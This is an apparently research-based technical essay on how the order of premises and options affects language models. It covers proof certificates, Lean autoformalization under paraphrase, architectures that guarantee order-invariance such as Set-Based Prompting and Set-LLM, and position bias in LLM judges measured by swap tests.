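A model can often give the right answer without being able to supply a certificate that proves it. On satisfiable EquivalenceCore problems with 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B answered "satisfiable" every time but gave valid values for the variables in only 8.3% of cases. Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly in 93.3% of cases but never gave valid values. It also called 88.3% of the unsatisfiable problems satisfiable, so its high score was due in large part to a tendency to answer "satisfiable".

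The opposite answer, that the clauses cannot all hold, needs a different kind of certificate, because one failed set of values does not rule out the others. Take these four clauses:

- P is false or Q is true
- P is false or Q is false
- P is true or R is true
- P is true or R is false

The clauses "not P or Q", "not P or not Q", "P or R" and "P or not R" cannot all be true. If P is true, the first clause makes Q true and the second makes it false. If P is false, the last two clauses conflict over R in the same way. This proof is short, but when clauses can contain three or more letters, a proof may be vastly longer than the problem. Es-sebbani and colleagues did not ask models for proofs, so a correct guess of "unsatisfiable" earned full credit.

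The same asymmetry applies to proofs. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, but showing that it does not follow takes a counterexample, a case where every premise is true and the conclusion is false. For example, A does not follow from "If A then B" and "B", because A could be false while B is true. In mathematics, showing that no proof exists can require a separate proof about the axioms.

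A model may fail to find a proof only because of the order of the premises. If it then reports that no proof exists, Lean cannot correct the report because it contains no proof to check. Yu and colleagues avoid this mistake in ACE, a program that compares formal statements. ACE reports that two statements are equivalent or inequivalent only when it has a Lean-checked proof, and otherwise reports that the comparison is inconclusive.

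### Retrying other orderings

A user with a checker can take advantage of order-sensitivity by trying several orderings and keeping any proof that passes. Suppose a model proves a theorem under 80% of orderings. If its failures are independent, it fails on all three orderings it tries 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so it succeeds at least once 99.2% of the time.

That figure is too optimistic if 80% is an average over many theorems. A model might prove 80% of theorems under every ordering and the rest under none, in which case retrying would gain nothing. Or it might prove half of the theorems under every ordering and the other half under 60% of orderings. Three tries would then prove 96.8% of them. If s is the share of orderings that work for a given theorem, the success rate after three independently drawn orderings is

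1 − average of (1 − s)³

When s averages 80%, the result can be anywhere from 80% to 99.2%. It reaches 99.2% only if s is the same for every theorem.

Repeated attempts at a theorem seldom fail independently, because some theorems are hard in any form. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 78.4% of the original statements in eight attempts and only 79.5% in 64. If each batch of eight had an independent 78.4% chance of proving each theorem, eight batches would have proved more than 99.99% of them. When Olejniczak and colleagues divided the 64 attempts among eight equivalent versions of each statement, the score rose to 80.8% with versions from their benchmark and to 81.5% with versions that a program generated during the test.

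The gain was larger on transformed inequality problems, where the score rose from 37.3% to 45.5%. On the untransformed versions of those problems, the score fell from 66.7% to 64.7%, perhaps because the model does best with familiar wording and the rewrites used up some of its attempts. Olejniczak and colleagues prove that spreading attempts over more versions never hurts on average, but the proof assumes that no version is easier than the others in advance.

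Changing which facts a prover can use also produces only modest gains. In *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025), combining several methods of choosing those facts raised the share of theorems proved from 30.1% to 34.5%. *Learned Interventions in Lean 4 grind* (2026) examines an automated Lean tactic that is not a language model, and attributes most of its failures to a missing idea, such as an intermediate step, that no extra fact would supply. Adding useful facts to 1,484 problems let the tactic prove 27 more but made it fail on 20 it had proved without them, so the total rose only from 76 to 83. Adding the facts only after an attempt without them has failed would keep the original 76 proofs and add the 27 new ones, for a total of 103.

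Trying several orderings and keeping any proof that passes is safe only because Lean rejects invalid proofs. Suppose a model with no checker endorses a false claim under 20% of orderings, and its errors are independent. A user who tries three orderings and accepts any endorsement will accept the false claim 48.8% of the time. A majority vote reduces this to 10.4%. But if the model is right about true claims under 80% of orderings, a majority vote accepts them only 89.6% of the time, compared with 99.2% when a checker can pick out a valid proof.

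### Proving the wrong statement

This section has so far assumed that the formal statement is correct, but most questions are written in ordinary language and have to be translated first. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines autoformalization as turning informal mathematical propositions into formal ones that a program can verify. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement. If a model's translation depends on how the question is worded or ordered, Lean may accept a valid proof of a different claim from the one in the question.

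A mistranslation is easier to notice when the translated statement is false, because the model will find no proof of it and the user will see the failure. A statement that is true but weaker than the original is more dangerous, because the model may prove it. Contradictory premises are worse still, since any conclusion follows from them.

Several common translation errors involve order. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) has a checklist that includes swapping the arguments of a relation, reversing an implication, and changing the order of "for all" and "there exists". "For every number there is a larger one" is true of the whole numbers, but swapping the quantifiers gives "there is a number larger than every number", which is false.

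A formula also does not fix the meaning of its own symbols. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) defines a translation as one that may omit the labels connecting symbols to ordinary words, which leaves the reader to infer them from context. If a model writes Parent(x, y) to mean "x is a parent of y" in one premise and "y is a parent of x" in another, a logic program cannot detect the mistake.

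### Lean 4 translation under rewording

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how changes in the input affect translation into Lean 4. None reports results for reordering alone, so their evidence concerns paraphrase.

In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) reworded theorem statements using fixed rules, such as replacing "if P then Q" with "whenever P, Q". They had four OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, and three open-weight models translate the original and reworded versions into Lean. For the OpenAI models, the two translations were provably equivalent in 19% to 50% of pairs on undergraduate mathematics and 45% to 56% on competition problems. One group of rules, labelled "organization", may include some reordering. Under these rules, 44.9% of pairs on the competition problems were provably equivalent, close to the overall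 rate of about 48%.

These percentages may be unreliable. Feng and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent if either Lean statement fails to compile, meaning that Lean cannot read it as well-formed. But they report that both statements compiled in only 7% to 21% of pairs, so consistency rates of up to 56% should be impossible. Their more useful finding is that most inconsistencies came from invalid Lean code, such as invented names for library definitions. When both versions compiled, they were usually almost identical. A compilation error is easy to notice and results in a missed proof, whereas an unnoticed change of meaning could lead someone to accept the wrong theorem.

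In one of their examples, the meaning does change. The informal claim is that for n greater than 1, the remainders modulo n do not form a group under multiplication. Every element of a group must have an inverse, and 0 has none. When the claim began with "Prove that", OpenAI's o3 translated it as a statement that no group structure exists on the n remainders. When it began with "We show that", o3 wrote that some remainder has no multiplicative inverse. Feng and colleagues treat the first version as correct because it is equivalent to the benchmark's reference answer, and the second as too weak.

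The first version does not mention multiplication. It rules out every group operation on the remainders, but addition is one, so the statement is false and has no proof. The second version is true and much closer to the informal claim. The reference translation appears to be wrong, and comparing models' outputs with it would not reveal the error.

Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet paraphrase each informal statement in full. On undergraduate problems, 37.5% of Claude's first translations into Lean compiled when it worked from the original text, compared with 45.3% from GPT-4o mini's paraphrases and 47.2% from its own. For GPT-4o mini, the rate fell from 9.7% to about 7% with either set of paraphrases. The models wrote the paraphrases by putting the formal statements into words, so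 Claude may have improved because the paraphrases followed the structure of the Lean code more closely than the original text did.

Gui and colleagues asked seven models to translate 744 problems and their entire proofs, in the original wording and in four paraphrased styles. The instructions for the paraphrases forbade reordering the steps of an argument. A translation counted as correct if it passed Lean's check and a judge model found both its statement and its proof faithful. On competition problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate ranged from 17.2% to 22.5% across the five styles, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's from 1.2% to 12.7%.

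Much of this variation may be due to chance. Gui and colleagues repeated the test with eight outputs per input for three of the models. For one, ProofBridge, two outputs differed in correctness 18.4% of the time when they came from the same text and 20.1% of the time when they came from different styles. Across the three models and both sets of problems, changing the style added only 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points to the disagreement from sampling.

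Retrying can produce more proofs that pass Lean's check, but it does not solve this problem, because Lean cannot check whether a translation is faithful. When Gui and colleagues let ProofBridge make eight attempts and kept the first that passed, the share of competition problems with a passing output rose from 37.9% to 87.3%. But the rate at which correctness differed between two styles of the same problem also rose, from 20.2% to 24.7%.

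### Checking the steps of an informal argument

Translation can also help check a model's reasoning, not only its conclusion. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) describes a system that translates questions about everyday objects into first-order logic, a formal language with "for all" and "there exists". The program Prover9 then tests whether the conclusion follows. Reordering the translated premises may affect how long Prover9 searches, but it cannot make an invalid inference valid. The difficulty, again, is judging whether the translation is accurate.

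A translator used for checking proofs has to preserve their mistakes. Gui and colleagues tested this by changing one number or symbol in an informal proof. For example, if a proof derives 2x = 14 from 2x + 3 = 17, the edited version might have 2x = 16. A faithful translation keeps the 16, and Lean then rejects the step. Among outputs in which the researchers could locate the edited part, five of the seven models kept the change only 6.3% of the time on average. The two built specifically to translate proofs kept it 41.8% and 26.1% of the time. In the other cases, the models restored the original number or symbol.

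In another test, the researchers deleted the justification for a step but kept its result. On competition problems, the models supplied their own justification in 57% to 86% of the outputs that could be classified. This resembles the invented facts that Chen and colleagues found after reordering premises. If a model writes "B is true" before deriving B, a translator may fill in the derivation and produce a valid Lean proof. That proof verifies the conclusion without verifying the model's original argument, and it hides the error that reordering caused. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts asked for code that compiles, which may have encouraged such repairs.

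*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instructs a model to divide a proof into numbered parts and place each part after the ones it depends on, without repairing the argument or adding missing justifications. These instructions make it easier to spot a fact used before it is established, but only if the model follows them.

### Checking the translation

If a trusted formal version of a statement exists, a program can compare a new translation with it. A common test checks whether each version can be proved from the other, but this is too permissive. Lean can prove that 1 + 1 = 2 if and only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true, because both are theorems. Yu and colleagues found that BEq+, a tool based on this test, accepted 94% to 96% of such pairs of unrelated theorems. LeanScorer, which relies on a language model's judgment, accepted 42% of translations with a small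 change that altered the meaning. Their own program, ACE, accepted none of either kind.

For statements with premises, ACE compares the premises and the conclusions separately. If one version has premises H₁ to Hₘ and conclusion C, and the other has premises K₁ to Kₙ and conclusion D, it requires proofs that

(H₁ and … and Hₘ) is equivalent to (K₁ and … and Kₙ)

C is equivalent to D

Reordering the premises never affects this test, because the order of statements joined by "and" does not matter. The program can also reorder variables within a run of "for all" or a run of "there exists" if none depends on another, but it cannot move a variable from one kind of run to the other. These rules specify exactly which reorderings of a formal statement are harmless. The test does not help when the reference is wrong, as in the example about groups, or when no reference exists.

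When there is no reference translation to compare against, translating a rule into logic and back offers a partial check. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent, meaning that no situation would make them disagree. Depending on the model and the area of law, 45% to 67% of rules passed at first, and 79% to 86% passed after the models had up to three rounds to look for the faulty translation and repair it.

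An unfaithful translation can still pass. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version and the second translation will lack it too, so the two formulas will match even though both are wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare each original rule with its English back-translation. It classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that passed and about 29% of those that failed. That model also makes mistakes, so these figures are rough estimates.

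A small human check was more favourable to the translations. One of the researchers judged 13 of 14 passing translations faithful and found a minor error in the other. The researcher also judged 8 of 11 failing translations faithful, which suggests that the error often arises later in the round trip. A failure is therefore only weak evidence that a translation is wrong, though it is still a reason to inspect it.

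The same solver could test for order-sensitivity directly. A model would translate a rule twice, with its conditions in a different order each time, and the solver would compare the translations. If reordering the conditions does not change the rule's meaning, any disagreement would prove that at least one translation is wrong, and the solver could give a situation in which they differ. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the translations are correct, because both might omit the same condition.

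## Guaranteeing that a model ignores order

A checked proof can be trusted without trusting the model that wrote it, but most answers come without such a proof. Someone who relies on one of these answers may want to know that the model would have given the same answer for any order of the premises. Testing some orderings shows only how the model behaves on those, unless they are chosen at random, in which case the results also give a statistical bound on how often the answer changes among the rest. A designer can also build a model whose output cannot depend on the order of the premises, and prove this for every ordering at once.

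### What random orderings can establish

Ten premises have 10! = 3,628,800 orderings. Suppose a tester draws 300 of them at random, and the model gives the same answer each time as it gave for the original order. If a share p of all orderings would change the answer, the chance that 300 draws miss every one of them is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance is 5% when p is 0.99% and smaller when p is larger. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the orderings, or about 36,000, change the answer.

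Fewer draws give a much looser limit. With six draws, the number of orderings Paruchuri and colleagues used for each item, the limit would be 39%. Lowering it to a single ordering would take almost 11 million random draws, three times the number of possible orderings.

The bound covers only one problem. A tester could instead try one random ordering for each of 300 randomly chosen problems. If no answers flip, the bound is again about 1%, but it applies to the average over problems, so one problem in a hundred could flip under every new ordering. The bound also assumes that orderings are uniformly random, which isn't how people write premises. It assumes a fixed model too, so the result is out of date once the provider updates the model.

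It also doesn't protect against someone who chooses the order to cause a mistake, because that person needs only one bad ordering. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) measured the gap between average and worst-case accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and tried all 24 orders of the four options. Its average accuracy was 56.3%, but it was right in all 24 orders on only 26.9% of the questions. An adversary who picked the worst order for each question could reduce the model's accuracy almost to the 25% expected from guessing.

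### Where order enters the computation

A proof that a model ignores order has to rule out every way order can affect the output. The two main ones are causal attention, which lets a token draw only on earlier tokens, and position encoding. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, show how much causal attention can matter. They gave 21 open-weight models reading-comprehension problems, each with a passage, a question and four options. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the options.

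Their explanation is that when the passage comes last, the model's representations of the options contain no information from it.

Ok and Lee tested two other explanations for the gap and found little support for either. The first was that the models had seen fewer prompts with the passage last. If so, instruction training should widen the gap, because the usual layout is common there, but the gap was about the same with and without such training. Five worked examples with the passage last also raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The second explanation was that the models forgot the options while processing the passage, but when asked to repeat the options, they did so correctly 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

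Interventions in the computation give more direct evidence. When Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked attention from the options to it, accuracy fell to 42.5%, lower than with the passage last. This average probably exaggerates the effect, because several Qwen models fell to chance level, which suggests that the blocking disrupted them in other ways too. The ten Llama and Gemma models lost about 12 points on average, close to the 14 they lose when the passage comes last. In the reverse test, Ok and Lee copied the options' internal states from a run with the passage first into a run with the passage last, which recovered 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2.

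In their comparison of architectures, BERT and similar models with two-way attention showed no gap. However, these models scored only 21% to 24% on four-option questions, so they had no accuracy above chance to lose. Flan-T5 and Dream are more informative because they can do the task. Flan-T5, which also uses two-way attention on the prompt, lost 2.3 points. Dream, one of the masked diffusion models tested for the reversal curse, scored about 78% and lost at most 1.5 points. FalconMamba has no attention but still processes text from left to right, and it lost more than 18 points. The cause therefore seems to be left-to-right processing in general, and causal attention is its usual form.

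Writing out reasoning reduced the gap from 14.7 points to 7.5 in the open-weight models and from 11.8 to 2.0 in Gemini 3 Flash. This fits the explanation, since the tokens a model writes after the prompt can draw on the whole prompt.

In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) study a simplified model that receives a shuffled list and a description of how it was shuffled. They prove that with causal attention, which blocks each token from attending to later ones, no number of layers lets the model restore every such list. Restoring a shuffled list means moving at least one item from a later place to an earlier one, and causal attention carries no information in that direction. Two layers are enough if the designer removes this restriction or adds blank tokens after the list. The theorem is about restoring a list inside a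 model that lacks several standard parts, so it does not show that an ordinary model must change its final answer when the order changes.

### Invariance by construction

The simplest way to guarantee that order has no effect is to sort the options before the model receives them, so that every ordering produces the same prompt. Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DeciForm* on two models they had trained to pick from a list. Without sorting, 13.4% of one model's choices and 12.4% of the other's changed when the options were reversed, rotated or shuffled. No choices changed when the options were sorted by their character codes.

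Sorting the options alphabetically also works with a commercial model whose internals are closed, provided identical prompts get identical answers. But it does not remove position bias. A model that favours the first option will favour whichever comes first alphabetically, and shuffling the options before they are sorted will no longer reveal this.

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, remove the order instead of fixing it. Their method, Set-Based Prompting, makes two changes to how a model processes a prompt and leaves its weights alone. Take the question about Australia's capital, with the options "Sydney" and "Canberra":

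- **Position encoding:** both options start at the same position number. If the question ends at position 9, the first token of each option gets position 10.
- **Attention mask:** the tokens of "Sydney" can draw on the question and on earlier tokens of "Sydney", but not on "Canberra", and the reverse holds for "Canberra". Text after the options can draw on both.

Giving sentences the same position numbers is not enough if every token can attend to every other. Egressy and Stühmer give the example of a set containing "Paris is great" and "London is awful". The model would give the same output for "Paris is awful" and "London is great", because nothing indicates which adjective belongs to which city. Blocking attention between the sentences keeps each adjective with its city.

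The proof that order no longer matters follows one token i through one attention step. Its output is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the information that token j supplies and aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives it, which is zero if the mask blocks the pair.

1. Swapping two options changes no token's position number, so every token enters the first layer with the same numbers as before.
2. The swap also leaves the permitted pairs unchanged. A token before the options draws on none of them, a token inside an option draws only on the text before the options and on its own option, and a token after them draws on them all.
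3. Each weight depends only on the tokens' numbers, their positions and the mask, so every weight stays the same.
4. Each output is therefore a sum of the same terms, and the order of addition does not affect a sum.
5. The tokens leave the first layer with the same numbers, so the argument applies again to the second layer and to every later one.

The model computes the same final vector for the last token under every ordering, so it assigns the same probability to each possible next token. Two runs can still produce different outputs because of sampling.

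Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM takes the same approach but removes the causal mask within the prompt, so the question's tokens can also attend to the options that follow it. Some information about one option can then reach another through the question. The model needs training to work this way.

Step 4 of the proof holds for exact addition, but computers round their results. Egressy and Stühmer trained their models with 16-bit numbers but had to test them with 32-bit numbers, which are slower. They saw no flips at that precision. Because this is a test result, the guarantee is weaker for the running program than for the mathematics.

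Rounding can do more harm in a method that compares scores. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found this in PINE, an earlier method that arranges the parts of a prompt by how strongly they attract attention. Many of these scores come out equal in 16-bit numbers, and the arrangement may then depend on the original order. Tian and colleagues avoid such problems by sorting the options, even though their design already processes each one separately, so that the computer performs the same additions in the same sequence whatever order the user typed.

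### The cost in accuracy

Set-Based Prompting gives a model input unlike anything in its training. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared it with all 24 orders of the answer options on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The Llama 2 models did at least as well as with a typical order, but the Llama 3 models did as badly as with their worst order. Performance seemed to drop more for instruction-trained models than for their base models.

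Fine-tuning can recover the lost accuracy. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on MMLU questions in the new format. Training only to raise the probability of the correct answer lowered accuracy. Training that also pushed the correct answer's score a set margin above that of the best wrong answer worked much better. On CommonsenseQA, which was not in the training data, the fine-tuned model answered more questions correctly than the original had answered correctly in at least one of two orders. This comparison favors the fine-tuned model, since the original had no extra training on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text.

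Egressy and Stühmer make a fairer comparison, because they gave the ordinary model and Set-LLM the same training data. These are their results for Gemma 2B, in percent:

| Dataset (options) | Ordinary model: average over orders | Ordinary model: right in every order | Ordinary model: vote over orders | Set-LLM: one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (2) | 84.0 | 77.3 | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| SIQA (3) | 74.3 | 64.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
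| ARC-Challenge (4) | 56.3 | 26.9 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 77.9 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 80.2 |

The CommonsenseQA tests used 24 of the 120 possible orders. Across five models and the same four datasets, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average accuracy in 18 of 20 cases, so invariance did not generally reduce accuracy on these tasks.

It is less clear that invariance produced the gain. Egressy and Stühmer also trained a version of Gemma 2B with two-way attention in the prompt but ordinary position encoding. This version remained order-sensitive but scored 61.3% on ARC-Challenge, so more than half of the 8.7-point improvement there seems to come from two-way attention.

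All these models have at most 8 billion parameters, and Egressy and Stühmer tested only multiple-choice questions. Separating the parts of a prompt may do more harm in other tasks. Yoon and colleagues object that it prevents the model from interpreting one part in light of another, and that more is lost as the number of parts grows. In a deduction, the model could connect one rule with another only while processing the tokens after the premises.

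An experiment by McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggests a compromise between accuracy and order-independence. They hid an answer in one of ten documents and treated either the ten documents or a few groups of them as an unordered set. Accuracy was best with only a few groups. But with two groups of five, the guarantee covers swapping the groups and does not cover reordering the documents within a group.

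Yoon and colleagues' own method, RoToR, keeps the parts connected. It arranges them in a circle in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, and numbers the positions so that the model processes each part as if it came last, with access to all the others. The arrangement still depends only on the parts' content.

### Averaging and voting over orderings

A user who cannot change a model's internals can run it on many orderings of the input and combine the answers. If the user runs every possible ordering, the combined answer does not depend on the input's original order, because reordering the input only changes the sequence of the same runs. The user must also break ties by content, since a random choice could differ each time. Running every ordering takes 24 runs for four options and 3,628,800 for ten premises.

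Using only rotations takes four runs for four options, but Egressy and Stühmer point out that it does not guarantee the same answer for every ordering. The 24 orderings fall into six groups, each made up of the four rotations of one list. A vote over rotations gives the same result for every ordering in a group, such as ABCD and BCDA, but can give a different result for an ordering in another group, such as ABDC.

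Averaging over a random sample of orderings only approximates the average over all of them, though the approximation improves as the sample grows. *Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and Awada, 2025) studies this for yes-or-no questions about a set of evidence passages, where the model gives a probability of "yes" for each ordering. The sample size needed for a given precision does not depend on how many orderings exist. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, 738 random orderings are enough to be 95% confident that the sampled average is within 5 percentage points of the full average, whether there are ten passages or a hundred.

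Estimating the average over orderings is much easier than showing that no ordering changes the answer. But if the full average is close to 50%, the verdict can still change from one sample of orderings to another. With a full average of 52%, one sample might give 54% and another 49%.

Chlon and colleagues also bound how far the probability for a typical ordering lies from the average. If the effect of moving a passage by one place is inversely proportional to the passage's rank in the list, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of passages. The spread they measured on 3,059 questions followed this pattern. The bound applies to the average distance, so a few orderings can lie much further away.

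A program could get exact invariance from a small number of runs by sorting the options and then averaging over the rotations of the sorted list. Every ordering typed by a user would lead to the same few prompts. Each option would also appear once in each position, which reduces the alphabetical bias that sorting alone leaves. The invariance is exact only if the model gives identical output for identical prompts.

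### What a proof of invariance establishes

Invariance to order does not make a model accurate, since a program that answers "yes" to every question is also invariant. While developing Set-LLM, Egressy and Stühmer removed both the position encoding and the causal mask from Gemma 2B, so the model treated its prompt as an unordered collection of words and could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". It was perfectly invariant but scored 32.1% on ARC-Challenge.

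Chlon and colleagues note that an average over orderings can be stable but wrong when the evidence is inadequate, so they add a rule for declining to answer. In a test on 528 questions, the rule kept unsupported answers below about 1%, but the model declined to answer roughly a quarter of them.

A proof of invariance is still valuable in combination with a test of correctness:

1. The model gives the same answer for every ordering of these ten premises.
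2. It gives the correct answer for one ordering.
3. The correct answer is the same for every ordering.
4. Therefore, the model gives the correct answer for all 3,628,800 orderings.

The argument is valid, and it replaces millions of tests with one. A single wrong answer likewise shows that the model is wrong under every ordering. An adversary gains nothing by rearranging the premises, although rewording them or adding irrelevant ones may still work.

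The third premise is the user's responsibility. Set-Based Prompting needs special markers in the prompt to show where the set begins and ends and where each part ends. The proof holds even if the markers are in the wrong place. If a user marks "Amanda and Beau fell in love" and "they got married" as a set and asks which came first, the model is certain to give the same answer for both orders. If the order was meant to show what happened first, that answer must be wrong for one of them.

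McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that numbering the options improved accuracy, but they warn that the numbers bring an order back in. The proof still applies if the text "A: Sydney" moves as a unit, but not if the tester gives Sydney the letter B after the move, because that changes the content of the set.

Many real prompts also contain both parts that can be reordered and parts that can't, such as a final option reading "none of the above". Yoon and colleagues handle these by running an ordinary model and an invariant one on the same question and taking the more confident answer, with a bonus for the ordinary model. This preserved accuracy on MMLU and made the answers more stable, but it no longer guarantees that order has no effect. Reordering the options can change the ordinary model's answer and its confidence, and therefore which model supplies the final answer.

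## Language models as judges: whether a verdict survives a swap

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares answers. Like most language models, judges come with no guarantee that they ignore the order of what they read. Developers use them to grade essays, summaries and advice, which no proof checker can verify and which take people a long time to read. The verdicts help developers rank models, pick the best of several answers, and select text for training new models. If a verdict depends on which answer the judge read first, the error carries over into all of these uses.

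### Ways of judging and the swap test

In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, it scores a single answer. Rubric-based judging adds written criteria to the prompt, such as a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5.

Pointwise judging, in which the judge sees only one answer at a time, may avoid the problem of order, but it often fails to separate good answers. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts. Several answers shared the top score on 77% to 78% of prompts when the judges could only accept or reject, on 60% to 66% with scores from 1 to 5, and on 40% to 47% with scores from 0 to 100. A program then has to choose among the top answers at random. Pairwise judging compares the answers directly, but it has to present one of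 them first.

In a swap test, the judge compares the same two answers, A and B, twice, with their order reversed the second time. The verdict survives the swap if the judge picks the same answer both times. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first will choose A once and B once, which is a flip.

### Separating preference from position

A simple model shows what the swap test can measure. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50%. Let t be the judge's preference for A over B, and b the advantage it gives to the first answer. If the judge favours the second answer, b is negative. Then

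log-odds of picking A = t + b when A comes first

log-odds of picking A = t − b when A comes second

Suppose t = 0.4 and b = 1.0. When A comes first, the log-odds are 1.4, so the judge picks A 80% of the time. When A comes second, the log-odds are −0.6, and the judge picks A 35% of the time.

Someone who tested only the first order would see the 80% and could not tell what caused it. A judge with t = 1.4 and no position bias would give the same result. So would a judge with t = −0.6 and b = 2.0, which actually prefers B. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove this in general: adding any number to t and subtracting it from b leaves the results in that order unchanged. Testing both orders separates the two quantities:

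t = (1.4 + (−0.6)) / 2 = 0.4

b = (1.4 − (−0.6)) / 2 = 1.0

With no position bias, a judge with a t of 0.4 would pick A 60% of the time. Averaging the two probabilities instead of the log-odds gives 58%. The difference is small here but grows with b. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaged probabilities generally do not fit a single scale of quality.

Most judges return only a verdict, without a probability. If the judge in the example draws each verdict at random in these proportions, A will win both times on 28% of swap tests, B will win both times on 13%, and the verdict will flip on 59%. If the judge always gives its more probable verdict, it will flip on every pair for which b is larger in magnitude than t. Flips should therefore be most common on pairs of answers that the judge barely distinguishes, and the flip rate depends on both the judge and how many such pairs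 the test contains.

### How much position bias remains

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. They found that strong judges agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons, but that a judge could favour an answer because of its position. They proposed judging each pair of answers in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that swapping the order changed 25% to 50% of verdicts in studies from 2024 and 2025.

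*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) suggests that recent models' verdicts almost never depend on the order of the answers. The researchers swapped the answers in 439 pairs on topics from computer code to role play. They also sent each original prompt twice to measure how often verdicts changed without a swap. For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, swapping changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than repetition did. For two judges from 2024, it changed 37 and 21 more.

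Other studies from 2026 report much larger effects. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. Swapping the answers changed 14.7% of verdicts from MiniMax-M2.7, one of their stronger judges, and 32.0% from the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

Zhang and colleagues found an even stronger effect when Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries of the same news article. Order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. On 794 of them, it picked whichever summary came second, and on only one did it pick whichever came first. On the remaining 113, it presumably called a tie in one of the orders. The main experiment used 1,000 pairs, so if Haiku judged all of them, order affected its verdict on about nine in ten. In the notation above, the researchers estimate b at about −4.7. This means a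 summary shown first would have an even chance of winning only if the judge otherwise preferred it by about 110 to 1.

Noise accounts for some of the disagreement. The 14.7% is a raw flip rate, while Lukassen and colleagues subtract the changes that occur without a swap. In their study, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts when they repeated prompts of the same kind. If swapping added another 6 points, a plain swap test would show about 15% for that judge too. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because Yang and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0.1, which probably kept chance variation low.

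The form of the reply may also matter. Lukassen and colleagues asked their judges for a short explanation before the verdict, while Zhang and colleagues asked for a single letter. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. All eight had a position bias, and for one, swapping changed 24 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Two of these models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which showed no clear position bias as an ordinary judge. The difference may come from writing an explanation, from the decision models' further training, or from the way they report verdicts, and the study cannot separate these causes.

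However, a short reply does not always produce a strong position bias. The judges in Norman and colleagues' study also gave short verdicts, but Claude Haiku 4.5 favored one position only slightly on MT-Bench. Position bias therefore seems to depend on the prompt and the material as well as the model.

Norman and colleagues also use a measure that can hide flips. They take the share of all verdicts, over both orders, that go to the first answer, and report how far it is from 50%. Let x be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first answer both times, and y the share on which it picks the second both times. A stable pair adds one verdict to each position, so if there are no ties

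position bias = |x − y| / 2

As with RStd for multiple-choice questions, flips in opposite directions cancel out in the position bias score. Haiku's score of 0.041 means that it flipped on at least 8% of pairs, but it may have flipped on many more. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) asked judges which of two school texts is easier to understand. GPT-5.4-nano flipped on 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-mini on 20%. When they flipped, nano chose whichever text came first 61% of the time, and mini 97%. The formula gives a position bias of 0.02 for nano and 0.09 for mini, although they flipped about equally often.

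Letting a judge call a tie can also hide the bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) describes position bias as negligible in five judges because none scored above 0.04. The test showed each judge 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge could pass by noticing that the answers were the same. Gondara and colleagues ran a similar check on 4,000 identical pairs. They also had judges compare each of 500 answers with a different answer, in both orders, on a scale from −2 to +2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B called at least 95% of the identical pairs ties, but leaned toward the second answer by 0.33 points when the answers differed. Nemotron, the third judge, called only 42.3% of the identical pairs ties and leaned toward the first answer by 0.89 points.

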